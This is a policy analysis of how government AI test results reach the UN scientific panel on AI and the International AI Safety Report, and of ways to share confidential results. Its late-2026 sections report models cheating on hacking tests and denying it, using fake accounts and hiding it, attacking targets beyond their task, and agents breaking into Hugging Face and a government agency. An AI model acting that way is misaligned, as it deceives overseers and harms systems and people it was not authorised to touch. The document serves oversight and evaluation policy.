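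ICC (2025), a business organisation, commented on an early draft that would also have had the panel assess AI's capabilities, partly by "undertaking analysis" and identifying "model biases". The panel could have used that wording to justify running its own tests, though the drafters may only have meant desk research. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the revision of 4 June was less detailed than earlier versions. That UN General Assembly draft already confined the panel to existing research and no longer listed capabilities among its subjects. The panel still covers capabilities, since it could hardly assess the risks of AI without them. States adopted the final text without a vote, according to the General Assembly's official record.

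The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They were selected through an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't join. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes in its preliminary report that each member has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source.

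Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, including financial, professional and personal ones, and must keep doing so if they join. The June draft only encouraged disclosure. The final text requires donations to the panel to be public but doesn't mention publishing the disclosures, so outsiders can't rely on them to find out which members have worked for a testing institute or a developer.

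The resolution mentions thematic briefs only as a possible part of the annual report. The panel reads this more broadly, as permission to issue briefs in addition to the report. Separate briefs would suit model test results, which can go out of date within months. The panel has suggested briefs on the environment, child safety, governance instruments and several sectors, such as financial markets. Its list, which it says is incomplete, does not include cyberattacks or biological weapons.

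### No power to demand data, and no system for keeping it confidential

None of the resolution's 12 numbered paragraphs requires a state, company or institute to give the panel anything. Only candidates for the panel must disclose information, and only about their own interests. The European Commission can demand access to a model under the EU AI Act, but the UN panel cannot demand test results. It also has no testing budget. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and encourages others to donate.

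The resolution does not mention confidential material. It doesn't forbid the panel to receive any, but it sets no rules for storing it, deciding who may read it or dealing with a leak. The panel might be able to write such rules itself. The Council on Foreign Relations points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments never settled how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure and working methods. For the UN-backed panels on climate change and biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides these matters.

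Panel members have some legal protection as UN "experts on mission". The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes such experts' papers inviolable, so a government should not seize them. But a developer would worry more about a leak than a seizure, and the convention also gives experts immunity from legal process for what they say and write on their mission. The developer might therefore have no one to sue if a member disclosed its secrets.

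A confidential result would also be hard to use in the panel's report, which represents a broad consensus, although no member has to endorse every point. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, according to an automatic UN transcript. If only three members had seen a test result, they would struggle to persuade the other 37. If all 40 saw it, it would go to nationals of 37 countries, including the US, China, Russia and Iran. Members don't represent their governments, but that would probably not reassure a security agency deciding whether to release the result of a pathogen test.

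The Tech Policy Press commentary *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the panel for showing too little of its reasoning. It argues that the report smooths over disagreements it should have shown, and that scientists have to earn trust through transparency. Claims based on secret tests would make the panel's work even less transparent.

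### How a test result could still reach the panel

Published work is the only source the resolution clearly provides for, and the panel can use it quickly. Ressa said the report's figures run through May and the members wrote it in about a month and a half. The list includes an 8 May METR page on the length of tasks AI can complete and a news story from 1 June. The second International AI Safety Report had a cut-off about two months before publication. An institute's published result therefore has a good chance of being in time for the UN panel if the members notice it.

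States have no formal procedure for submitting evidence to the panel. They can speak at the sessions in the General Assembly and at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting where the panel presents its report. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from states. The UK could send the panel a result, but if the result was confidential, UK AISI would presumably need the developer's consent first. With that consent, it could usually publish the result. A submission would be more useful for pointing out results that are already public, as the UK could have done with the Trends Report.

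The resolution also allows the panel to consult outside experts informally, an option missing from the June draft. Institute staff could explain which published scores are out of date, how many attempts a model had, or whether a simulated network had defenders, all without breaching a testing agreement. The panel describes its first report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so it seems to have made little use of this option before July. The resolution doesn't require the panel to name the people it consults, so readers may not know when an institute or a company has influenced a passage.

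Developers can choose what to tell the panel about their own tests, whether in a private briefing or on a public web page. A public page is better for readers because others can examine it and object. A developer may need the institute's agreement before it passes on a government test result, depending on contract terms that neither side has published.

Finally, a panel member may already know a confidential result. According to Lennon and Mohamed, members have backgrounds in academia, the private sector, civil society and government. Some may have seen unpublished test results in other jobs, but joining the panel would not release them from a promise of confidentiality.

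Bengio, who has a leading role in both assessments, is the clearest link to the institutes. The Safety Report must also rely on published evidence, so his two roles don't create an official channel for unpublished results. However, they make it likely that someone on the UN panel knew the Trends Report existed, so its absence from the panel's report is harder to explain.

The UN panel's secretariat has no comparable link to a testing institute. Its support staff come from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the United Nations University, with rapporteurs from other parts of the UN. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. None of the people it lists as secretariat or drafting support gives a testing institute as an affiliation, so the panel was less likely to learn of confidential results informally and had less help finding public ones.

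### What the 386 references contain

The table sorts the panel's references into the same six kinds as the earlier counts, this time for the whole list. More than 40 entries repeat a work listed elsewhere, so the panel cites roughly 340 different works. As before, the table counts only the company and independent documents that are easiest to identify.

| Kind of evidence | Number in the UN panel's list |
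|---|---|
| Government test of a named model | 0 |
| Government results without model names | 0 |
| Research by institute staff | 1 paper on persuasion (listed twice) and probably 1 on cyberattacks |
| Developer's document that mentions a government test | None identified; the list has no system cards |
| Developer's own tests | 2 Anthropic pages on Claude Mythos Preview and 7 technical reports on other companies' models, plus some research papers |
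| Tests by academics or independent evaluators | 4 entries from METR and 2 from Epoch AI on test scores, plus many academic papers |

Three more entries are earlier assessments, so they don't fit the table. Two are for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listed once from its website and once as a preprint, and the third is for the first Key Update, from October 2025.

The list gives no affiliations for research papers, so a few others may have a co-author from an institute. Even so, institute research makes up at most about 1% of the list, which includes no official test results. The second Safety Report, by contrast, cited several UK AISI publications.

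The comparison is slightly unfair to the UN panel, because well over half of its report's references are about the economy, health, education, languages, children, human rights and other subjects that the institutes barely test. But for the report's passages on capabilities, evaluation and cyberattacks, the panel relies on METR, Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress), academic papers and Anthropic.

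The seven technical reports contribute less than their number suggests, because the panel cites them to show that the models exist, not to report their scores. They cover models such as Meta's LLaMA, DeepSeek-R1 and South Korea's HyperCLOVA X, and the panel cites them in a short history of open AI development.

Haste probably explains some of the omissions. The members first met in March 2026, held more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and finished within three months. The duplicate references suggest that separate teams wrote different parts and that nobody had time to merge their reference lists properly. As with the Safety Report, the members drew partly on work they knew. The reference list includes work by at least nine of the 40 members, some of whom appear several times. A member from a testing institute might have added the institute's work in the same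 way.

### Borrowing from the International AI Safety Report

The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report in seven places and the Key Update in one. It uses the Safety Report mostly to support claims about governance. The report is the source for the evidence dilemma and for the statement that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". The panel also cites it for progress in training methods, the ways AI can depart from human goals, and AI systems' gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

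These could have been indirect citations of government tests, but none includes a result from an institute. The panel also leaves out the Safety Report's most important biological finding, about the extra safeguards that several companies added in 2025. It says only that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, without naming the risks.

Listing the Safety Report twice could make a claim look better supported than it is. More seriously, a government might treat the two assessments as independent confirmation of each other. Both involve Bengio, and they share some sources and, in places, the same argument. When the UN panel cites the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma, its agreement adds the judgment of 40 more experts but no new data.

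The panel's report cites the Key Update only once, and imprecisely, in saying that "recent evaluation standards" show how the risks of advanced models extend to helping private actors with biological threats. The Key Update is a review of research, not a testing standard, and it came out six months before the Mythos evidence presented around it in the report.

### What the panel took from institute research

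*Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is reference 29 in the panel's first report. UK AISI staff probably wrote it, because its subject closely matches the institute's tests of simulated attacks on whole networks. The panel cites it to show that evaluation is moving from fixed questions to environments where a model has to act. It cites the paper alongside a study of how well models do economically valuable work.

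The panel is right about the method. A model can memorise the answers to a public quiz, but it can't get through a network by recalling a single answer, because each step depends on the result of the last. The panel adds that such environments cost more to build and that few organisations have invested enough in them. But it doesn't say how far the models in the paper got, and its later passages on cyberattacks don't mention the paper again, so a minister reading the report wouldn't learn what the test showed.

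The panel made more use of the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, half of them at UK AISI. It cites the study in three parts of the report, under two reference numbers, and gives its results. The study found that additional training after a model's main training increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27%.

However, the percentages are hard to interpret because they lack a baseline. The 51% may come from the small open model's rise from about six points to nine on the study's 100-point scale, an increase of roughly half. A reader who saw only the percentage might think the model changed half of its users' minds.

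The panel also writes that small open models can match "frontier-model persuasiveness" and that virtually anyone could use them. In the study, the small model matched only the older version of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that small models had caught up with the best ones. The small model also needed a second model to choose its replies, which takes more work than downloading a chatbot. The worry is still reasonable, because open models have improved since then.

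Institute research, then, reached both assessments when it was written up as a scientific paper. The UN panel lists the persuasion study as a paper in *Science* and the cyberattack study as a preprint. Neither entry mentions an institute, so a reader of the list could easily miss the institutes' contribution.

### The box on Claude Mythos Preview

The panel devotes nearly two pages to the hacking ability of frontier models, and most of its evidence is about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It cites Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to secure important software, and an article by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The only other source it cites in those pages is the Key Update. Four of its five examples have no reference of their own, but they appear to come from Anthropic's announcement.

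A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. A model also used already public flaws in the Linux kernel to build working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a computer. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known flaw, the new models scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier.

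Mozilla's figures are the best evidence in the box, because Mozilla had to fix the bugs and did not build the model. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a surge of 1,000%, but the increase is about 1,300% to 2,000%. The figures also reflect the combined work of the model and Mozilla's engineers, who may have worked harder once the reports started arriving.

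UK AISI had tested the same model and reported results that May. Mythos Preview completed the simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3. The panel used other sources from the second half of May, so it could probably have included these results.

They would have shown a different ability from finding a flaw in a program, which is only part of an attack. An intruder also has to get from one machine to the next without getting lost. If each of the 32 steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 98% per step to finish 60% of its attempts. In a real attack, a model can try again after a mistake, but the calculation still shows how demanding a long chain of steps is.

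The box doesn't give the number of attempts behind the OpenBSD, FFmpeg or Linux findings, so a reader can't tell whether the model found them on its first try or after thousands. UK AISI's score does count failed runs, which were four of ten for Mythos Preview. Ten runs per model are too few to establish which model is better at hacking, because the results are consistent with true success rates from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. The test does show that both can sometimes finish the whole attack.

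The comparison with GPT-5.5 may be the most useful part for a government. The panel notes that developers restricted access to these models, and draws lessons about how much depends on a single company's decisions. If a rival's model could carry out the same attack, restricting Mythos Preview would gain less time than the box suggests. The panel also calls the restricted models "specialized defensive models", which is hard to reconcile with a model that had completed a simulated attack six times.

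UK AISI's test has limits too, because it used a simulated network, whereas Mozilla's bug fixes were to software that people use. The best account would have included the test, the bug fixes and Anthropic's examples, and identified who produced each.

At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role. Ressa pointed to the Mythos box and said the facts were there. A government test of Mythos would have strengthened her answer without breaking the rule against recommendations.

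### The panel on what governments can see

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an imbalance between companies and society. Developers know their own systems and largely design the safety tests for them. Some disclosures are compulsory, but "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel contrasts this with the independent assessment of medicines and aircraft.

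This is a fair description of most countries, which have no institute and learn about a new model from its developer. It's incomplete for the UK and the US, whose institutes run their own tests and so produce data that doesn't come from the developer. The panel's source is the 2026 Safety Report, which used almost none of that data.

At the launch, Ressa made the broader claim that only developers could see how their systems behaved in the real world and that everyone else got "what they choose to share". She was talking mainly about real-world use, and she is probably right about that, because even an institute with early access doesn't normally see what millions of customers do with a model.

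The panel lists the institutes' network among the places where governments, developers and scientists can talk, though it considers all such venues partial and ad hoc. It also suggests that countries could build expertise by setting up their own institutes. But its report never uses an institute as a source for what a model can do, so it leaves out how widely UK AISI had tested these systems and how consistently it had got past their safeguards.

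Like the 2026 Safety Report, the panel's first report doesn't mention the test results that governments withhold, although the panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. Member states without an institute might ask London or Washington for a briefing if they knew these results existed.

### The non-military limit and biological weapons

The limit on the panel's subject became stricter as diplomats negotiated. One UN General Assembly draft said only that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. The revision of 17 July 2025 limited the panel's activities to that domain. The final resolution kept this limit in its preamble, where states normally put background rather than instructions, but the panel treats it as binding.

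The panel leaves out military uses of AI and autonomous weapons, as its mandate requires. It also leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. It can still consider misuse by people who don't work for a state, such as terrorist groups or individuals acting alone.

The panel's report has no separate section on chemical and biological misuse, and its main statement on the subject is a short item in a list of evidence gaps. The panel writes that studies, which it does not cite, show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the size of the risk is poorly understood.

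The limit doesn't explain the missing evidence, because the Trends Report had a suitable result on how much a frontier model helped civilians with little expertise to write a procedure for recovering a virus. The result would not have supplied all the missing evidence, since UK AISI left out the success rates, but it would have given member states a number to start from.

A model that can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes can do so for a criminal or a soldier, and the institute's test measures that ability without distinguishing between them. Under the resolution, the panel could cite the result and discuss what it means for attacks by private individuals, but it couldn't discuss a state's weapons programme, where the important question is how much a model helps people who are already experts.

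The same boundary may have affected the panel's account of cyberattacks. The 2026 Safety Report says that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their operations, whereas the UN panel's summary refers to "criminals and bad actors", which leaves open whether any state is involved. The panel may have chosen this phrase because of the resolution, or because it was the only one that 40 members from 37 countries would accept.

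The non-military limit could matter more as US testing moves towards the security agencies under the June 2026 order. The resolution would still let the panel cite a published test of whether a model could damage a civilian power grid, because a test isn't military just because an intelligence agency ran it. But a government that didn't want to share the result could invoke both the limit and secrecy, and the panel has no power to challenge either.

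The panel can return to these subjects before its next annual report, which will inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. The United Nations (2026) describes the 2027 edition as the panel's first comprehensive report. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. Until then, the panel can cite any test result an institute publishes, as long as the panel keeps to civilian uses of AI.

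## Late 2026: how confidential results could reach the next assessments

UK AISI published at least four sets of findings about recent models between July and December 2026. The next international assessments could therefore cite government tests of named models without using confidential results. American results are scarcer because the US center stopped publishing its research, as AP found in November.

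### Results the next reports can already cite

In July UK AISI reported that it had tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. This affects how other scores should be interpreted in an assessment, because a model that cheats can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

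On 4 August the institute said that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol models had acted more independently and deceptively than any it had seen before. In the worst case, Mythos used fake accounts imitating real people to get into a service and then tried to hide what it had done, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*. The institute said this was the first time such risks had appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that not every such incident is evidence of "rogue AI" and that developers benefit from hype about their own systems. His point about hype applies less here because a government institute reported the behaviour.

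The September report was about a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

Zero Energy followed on 1 December. The Jakarta Post reported that UK AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models. The next assessments may therefore include a comparison between developers. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Help Net Security noted that the institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

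The NCSC added that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, according to Mynet. The agency was advising British organisations, but the hacking evidence in the second International AI Safety Report is probably out of date too, because it dates from before December 2025.

None of these four publications is mainly about biological weapons. The second Safety Report relied heavily on developers' own conclusions on that subject, and the UN panel gave no figures on it, so confidential results could add more on biological weapons than on hacking.

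### The timetable for the next assessments

The UN panel has shown it can work quickly. On 21 September it released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in the summer. Cyberattacks were not on the list of possible brief topics the panel gave in July.

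The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, and does not predict a severe loss of control. The panel concludes that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can keep agents under control today.

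The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, had published an outside review of the incident in August. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that, according to the panel's brief, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures match METR's. Evidence from inside a company thus reached a UN document less than a month after outside investigators published it.

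UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the brief by encouraging experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes, to engage" further. This is the closest thing the panel has had to a public call for evidence. Institute staff could use his invitation to point the panel to the reports it missed in July, but the invitation doesn't release anyone from a testing agreement.

The panel's first report included figures from about a month before its release. If the panel works as quickly before the Global Dialogue of May 2027, its full report could use results published as late as March or April.

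A third International AI Safety Report is less certain. Bengio pledged continued support for such reporting in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), but that pledge is not an announcement of a new edition. The first two editions had research cut-offs around the start of December and came out about two months later. On the same timetable, an edition in February 2027 could cite the July, August and September findings, but Zero Energy would fall almost exactly on the cut-off. A Key Update could report it sooner, though none seems to have appeared since November 2025.

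### How other scientific assessments treat unpublished data

Experts on climate, cancer and pesticides have had to decide how to handle evidence the public can't read, and they have reached different conclusions.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives priority to peer-reviewed research but also accepts reports from governments, companies and research institutions. Its authors have extra responsibility for checking the quality of these reports, and they cannot cite results they have only been told about. If a source is not publicly available, the IPCC's reviewers can ask for a copy. Hundreds of experts from around the world review a typical draft, so a company's confidential document would not stay secret for long.

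The IPCC's procedure would allow an official test report like the one on o1 as a source, even though it has no academic author and was not published in a journal. The two AI assessments could also have cited such reports, but an explicit rule might have prompted someone to look for them.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), is stricter. For its Monographs on whether a substance can cause cancer, experts review studies that are published or accepted for publication. They can also use final public documents, such as government reports, if these contain enough information to judge the methods and results. IARC says it does this to be transparent and to avoid citing findings too early.

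Unlike IARC, the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) relies mostly on manufacturers' own unpublished studies. Independent experts read the studies in full and publish a summary and evaluation, while the manufacturers keep ownership of the data. WHO warns national regulators not to approve a product based on that evaluation unless they have the owner's permission or have received the data themselves.

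Both systems assessed the weedkiller glyphosate. IARC classified it in March 2015 as probably carcinogenic to humans. In May 2016 the JMPR concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. The two bodies were partly answering different questions, since IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all and the JMPR asks about the amounts people eat. The evidence they evaluated also differed. A published review article had summarised several long-term animal studies by manufacturers, but IARC's experts declined to evaluate some of them because the article and its supplement left out too much, including details of the statistical methods.

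That decision matters for an institute that plans to publish only a headline score, because a public summary can still be unusable by IARC's standard.

The EU AI Act has created a different kind of body, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts that advises the European Commission on general-purpose models. The panel can send the Commission a reasoned request for information it needs, and the Commission can then demand that information from the developer, which risks a fine if it refuses. The panel can also alert the Commission to a model it suspects of posing a serious risk. Its members must keep what they learn confidential and they write mainly for a regulator, so their access may add little to the public record.

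### One invented result under each set of rules

In this invented example, an institute tests an unreleased model, Model K, in October 2026. With its safeguards off, Model K breaks into a private simulated network in 14 of 20 attempts. The developer then abandons the model, and the testing agreement forbids either side from disclosing the result without the other's consent.

| Rules | Could the authors use the result? | What could they print? |
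|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Only if the institute wrote a report and reviewers could have copies | Nothing while the report is confidential; the full result afterwards |
| IARC | No | Nothing |
| JMPR | Yes, if the developer submitted the full study | The score, the method and the experts' criticisms, but not the study itself |
| EU scientific panel | Possibly, if the Commission could request it from the developer | No confidential details; the panel could send the Commission an alert |
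| International AI Safety Report | No | Nothing |
| UN panel | The resolution has no rule on this | Nothing without consent from the institute and the developer |

The EU entry is doubtful because the Act mostly concerns models that a company places on the European market, and nobody will sell Model K. In addition, the Commission can demand documents only from the developer, not from an institute in London or Washington.

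Only the JMPR's rules would put the score in print while the study stayed confidential. JMPR experts could write that a model had succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, that the true success rate was plausibly between 46% and 88%, and that the network had no human defenders. Readers would have nearly all the information they needed, but they couldn't check it.

The UN panel could not simply copy this system, however. Pesticide companies have a strong reason to take part, because the meeting's work leads to international limits on residues in food, which help their customers sell crops abroad. An AI developer that gave the UN panel a worrying test result would get nothing comparable. Pesticide studies also follow standard laboratory protocols, so experts know what a complete study looks like. For AI testing, the institutes' network finished its first guide to good practice only in 2026.

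### Delayed release

An institute and a developer could agree on a publication date before the test begins. For a model that goes on sale, the date could be a few weeks after launch, which is roughly what happened with Zero Energy. Model K would need a second deadline, such as six months after the test, that applies even if the developer never releases the model.

A similar proposal has been published for security incidents. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to keep a registry of significant incidents involving AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They said the registry should eventually become public, according to a Reuters story in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). It would not cover Model K, which attacked only a simulated network, but a registry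 of tests could also become public after a delay.

Even serious incidents can take months to become public. Australia's prime minister announced in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*.

Delaying publication deals well with most objections. No international group holds an early copy that could leak, and the institute can remove hazardous details before it publishes. Rival states see the result at the same time as everyone else. Readers can examine the method, but they can't repeat a test if the model is no longer available or the questions are private.

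Its main drawback is that results get old. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, then after a six-month delay the newest models could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the tested models could. Developers might also refuse to accept a date they can't move. But they would agree to it before anyone knew the score, which should be easier than agreeing to publish a result that has already embarrassed them.

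### Pooled figures

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* already pools results from many models without naming them. Developers have tolerated this, and the pooled results contain little confidential information that could leak. Pooling works well for showing slow trends, but it obscures a single alarming result. If nine other models succeeded in 30% of attempts on average, adding Model K's 70% would raise the average to only 34%.

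Reporting the best score instead of the average would keep the warning but make the model easier to identify, since only a handful of companies could have built it. An institute could instead report something less precise, for example that at least one unreleased model had completed the attack in more than half of its attempts. That would be enough for a minister deciding whether to strengthen a power company's defences, though not for a scientist comparing two models.

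Several institutes could pool their results to hide the source better, but only if their tests measure the same thing. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres called for comparable assessments and common terminology at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November. Without them, a combined figure could mix an easy test from one country with a hard one from another, and readers could not tell.

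### A summary that the institute signs

The institute could publish a one- or two-page summary of each confidential test and take responsibility for the summary's accuracy. For Model K, the summary might report that the model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and faced no defenders. It might also describe the state of the safeguards, the tools and time allowed, and how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. It would also list what the institute had left out and why. The developer could ask the institute to remove trade secrets but could not change the score or the conclusions.

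Such a page would be a public government document, so both AI assessments could cite it under their current rules. It would be more informative than a system card that describes the same test in one sentence. It might still fail IARC's standard if the institute withheld too much about the test environment.

Readers would have to trust the institute, and some governments would not. The Chinese government seems very unlikely to accept an American summary on trust after the political framing of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, and the US government would probably treat a Chinese summary the same way.

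A second institute from another country could repeat part of the test, or read the full record and sign the summary too. A co-signature would not let the public check the result, but it would give another government's experts a chance to catch mistakes or exaggerations before signing. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to a similar arrangement earlier in 2026, in which they would stress-test each other's public models, according to reporting by The Information that the Center for AI Safety relayed.

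### A reading room for a few authors

A few authors could read full test reports at an institute, without taking copies, and then decide what they can responsibly say in an assessment. This option is most like the pesticide meeting and would give the authors the most information. They could ask, for instance, why six of Model K's attempts failed or whether the private network contained an accidental shortcut.

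The UN panel would find it difficult to choose the readers. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. OpenAI or Anthropic would be unlikely to want a competitor's executive to study their unreleased models. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that the members also include Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. A company or a security agency would consider whether a member might misuse a report before agreeing to share it, though nothing suggests that any of these three would.

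Excluding members because of their nationality would damage a body that exists to represent every region. Excluding them because of their employer is easier to justify but requires good information about their interests. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. A developer could cite such ties as a reason to refuse, even if they had not affected anyone's judgment.

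The panel's independence causes another problem. The UN does not review or approve its findings, which protects them from political pressure but also means that no UN office would check a draft for confidential details before publication. The institute would want to check the draft itself, and critics could then accuse it of censoring the panel.

The readers could instead be scientists who belong to neither the panel nor a developer. They would check only whether the institute's signed summary matches its full record, and publish their finding under their own names. Panel members could cite both the summary and the finding without learning anything secret. The scientists could still leak the record, but there would be perhaps three or four of them, all accepted by both the institute and the developer.

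The International AI Safety Report could arrange this more easily, because UK AISI already hosts its secretariat and the writing group answers to one chair. It would still have to change its rule that evidence must be published, unless the readers' statement counted as publication.

A secure room also needs technology such as computers that let an outsider inspect test records but not copy them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes secure evaluation infrastructure among its priorities for risk assessment research.

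### Testing agreements that permit sharing

All these options depend on what the developer and the institute have agreed. A clause in each testing agreement could set out in advance which facts the institute may publish and when. It might cover the model's name after release, the headline score, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. The developer could remove anything on a short list, such as trade secrets or unfixed flaws, but not the score.

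The strongest objection is that developers test with UK AISI voluntarily and could stop, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the US administration had dropped its request that developers withhold new models from the institute. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing the Telegraph, says this followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. President Trump's spokespeople and the two companies gave no immediate comment to Reuters, whose story The Business Times ran as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

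In this case the institute lost access for reasons unrelated to publishing a result, and got it back without promising more secrecy. OpenAI also handed over GPT-6.2 Astra after two months in which UK AISI had published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models. This evidence covers only one company over a few months, but it suggests that developers can tolerate more publicity than the existing agreements seem to allow for.

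An institute that adopted the clause alone would still risk developers favouring a more discreet institute elsewhere. The institutes' network could reduce this risk by agreeing on one standard clause. Smaller institutes might object that they have the least bargaining power and would be the first to lose access. They could start with models already on sale, where a developer's threat to withdraw access matters least.

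Britain could propose such a clause when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the UK to help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC. At the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets. The call has been signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If such principles included publishing test results, a developer could no longer avoid publication by refusing a voluntary test. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls super intelligence, so the US is unlikely to support a binding version soon.

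### What the autumn promises require

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Reuters noted that the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism.

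As reported, neither the promise on evaluators nor the accord requires anyone to publish what the outsiders find. An auditor can work thoroughly and report only to the company's board. An embedded evaluator could learn more than an institute that has access to a model for two weeks, but still be unable to tell the public anything.

Promises about incidents go slightly further. In September, OpenAI announced a system for disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models, along with six new cases, The Indian Express reported. In October, the US government's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times. But a report to the government isn't necessarily public, and neither measure would cover Model K, which caused no incident.

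In their review of the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal environment and published their findings, which gave the UN panel usable evidence within weeks. A duty to publish could achieve similar results. If Anthropic and OpenAI's contracts gave embedded evaluators the same freedom to publish, the panel could cite the evaluators' findings under its existing rules.
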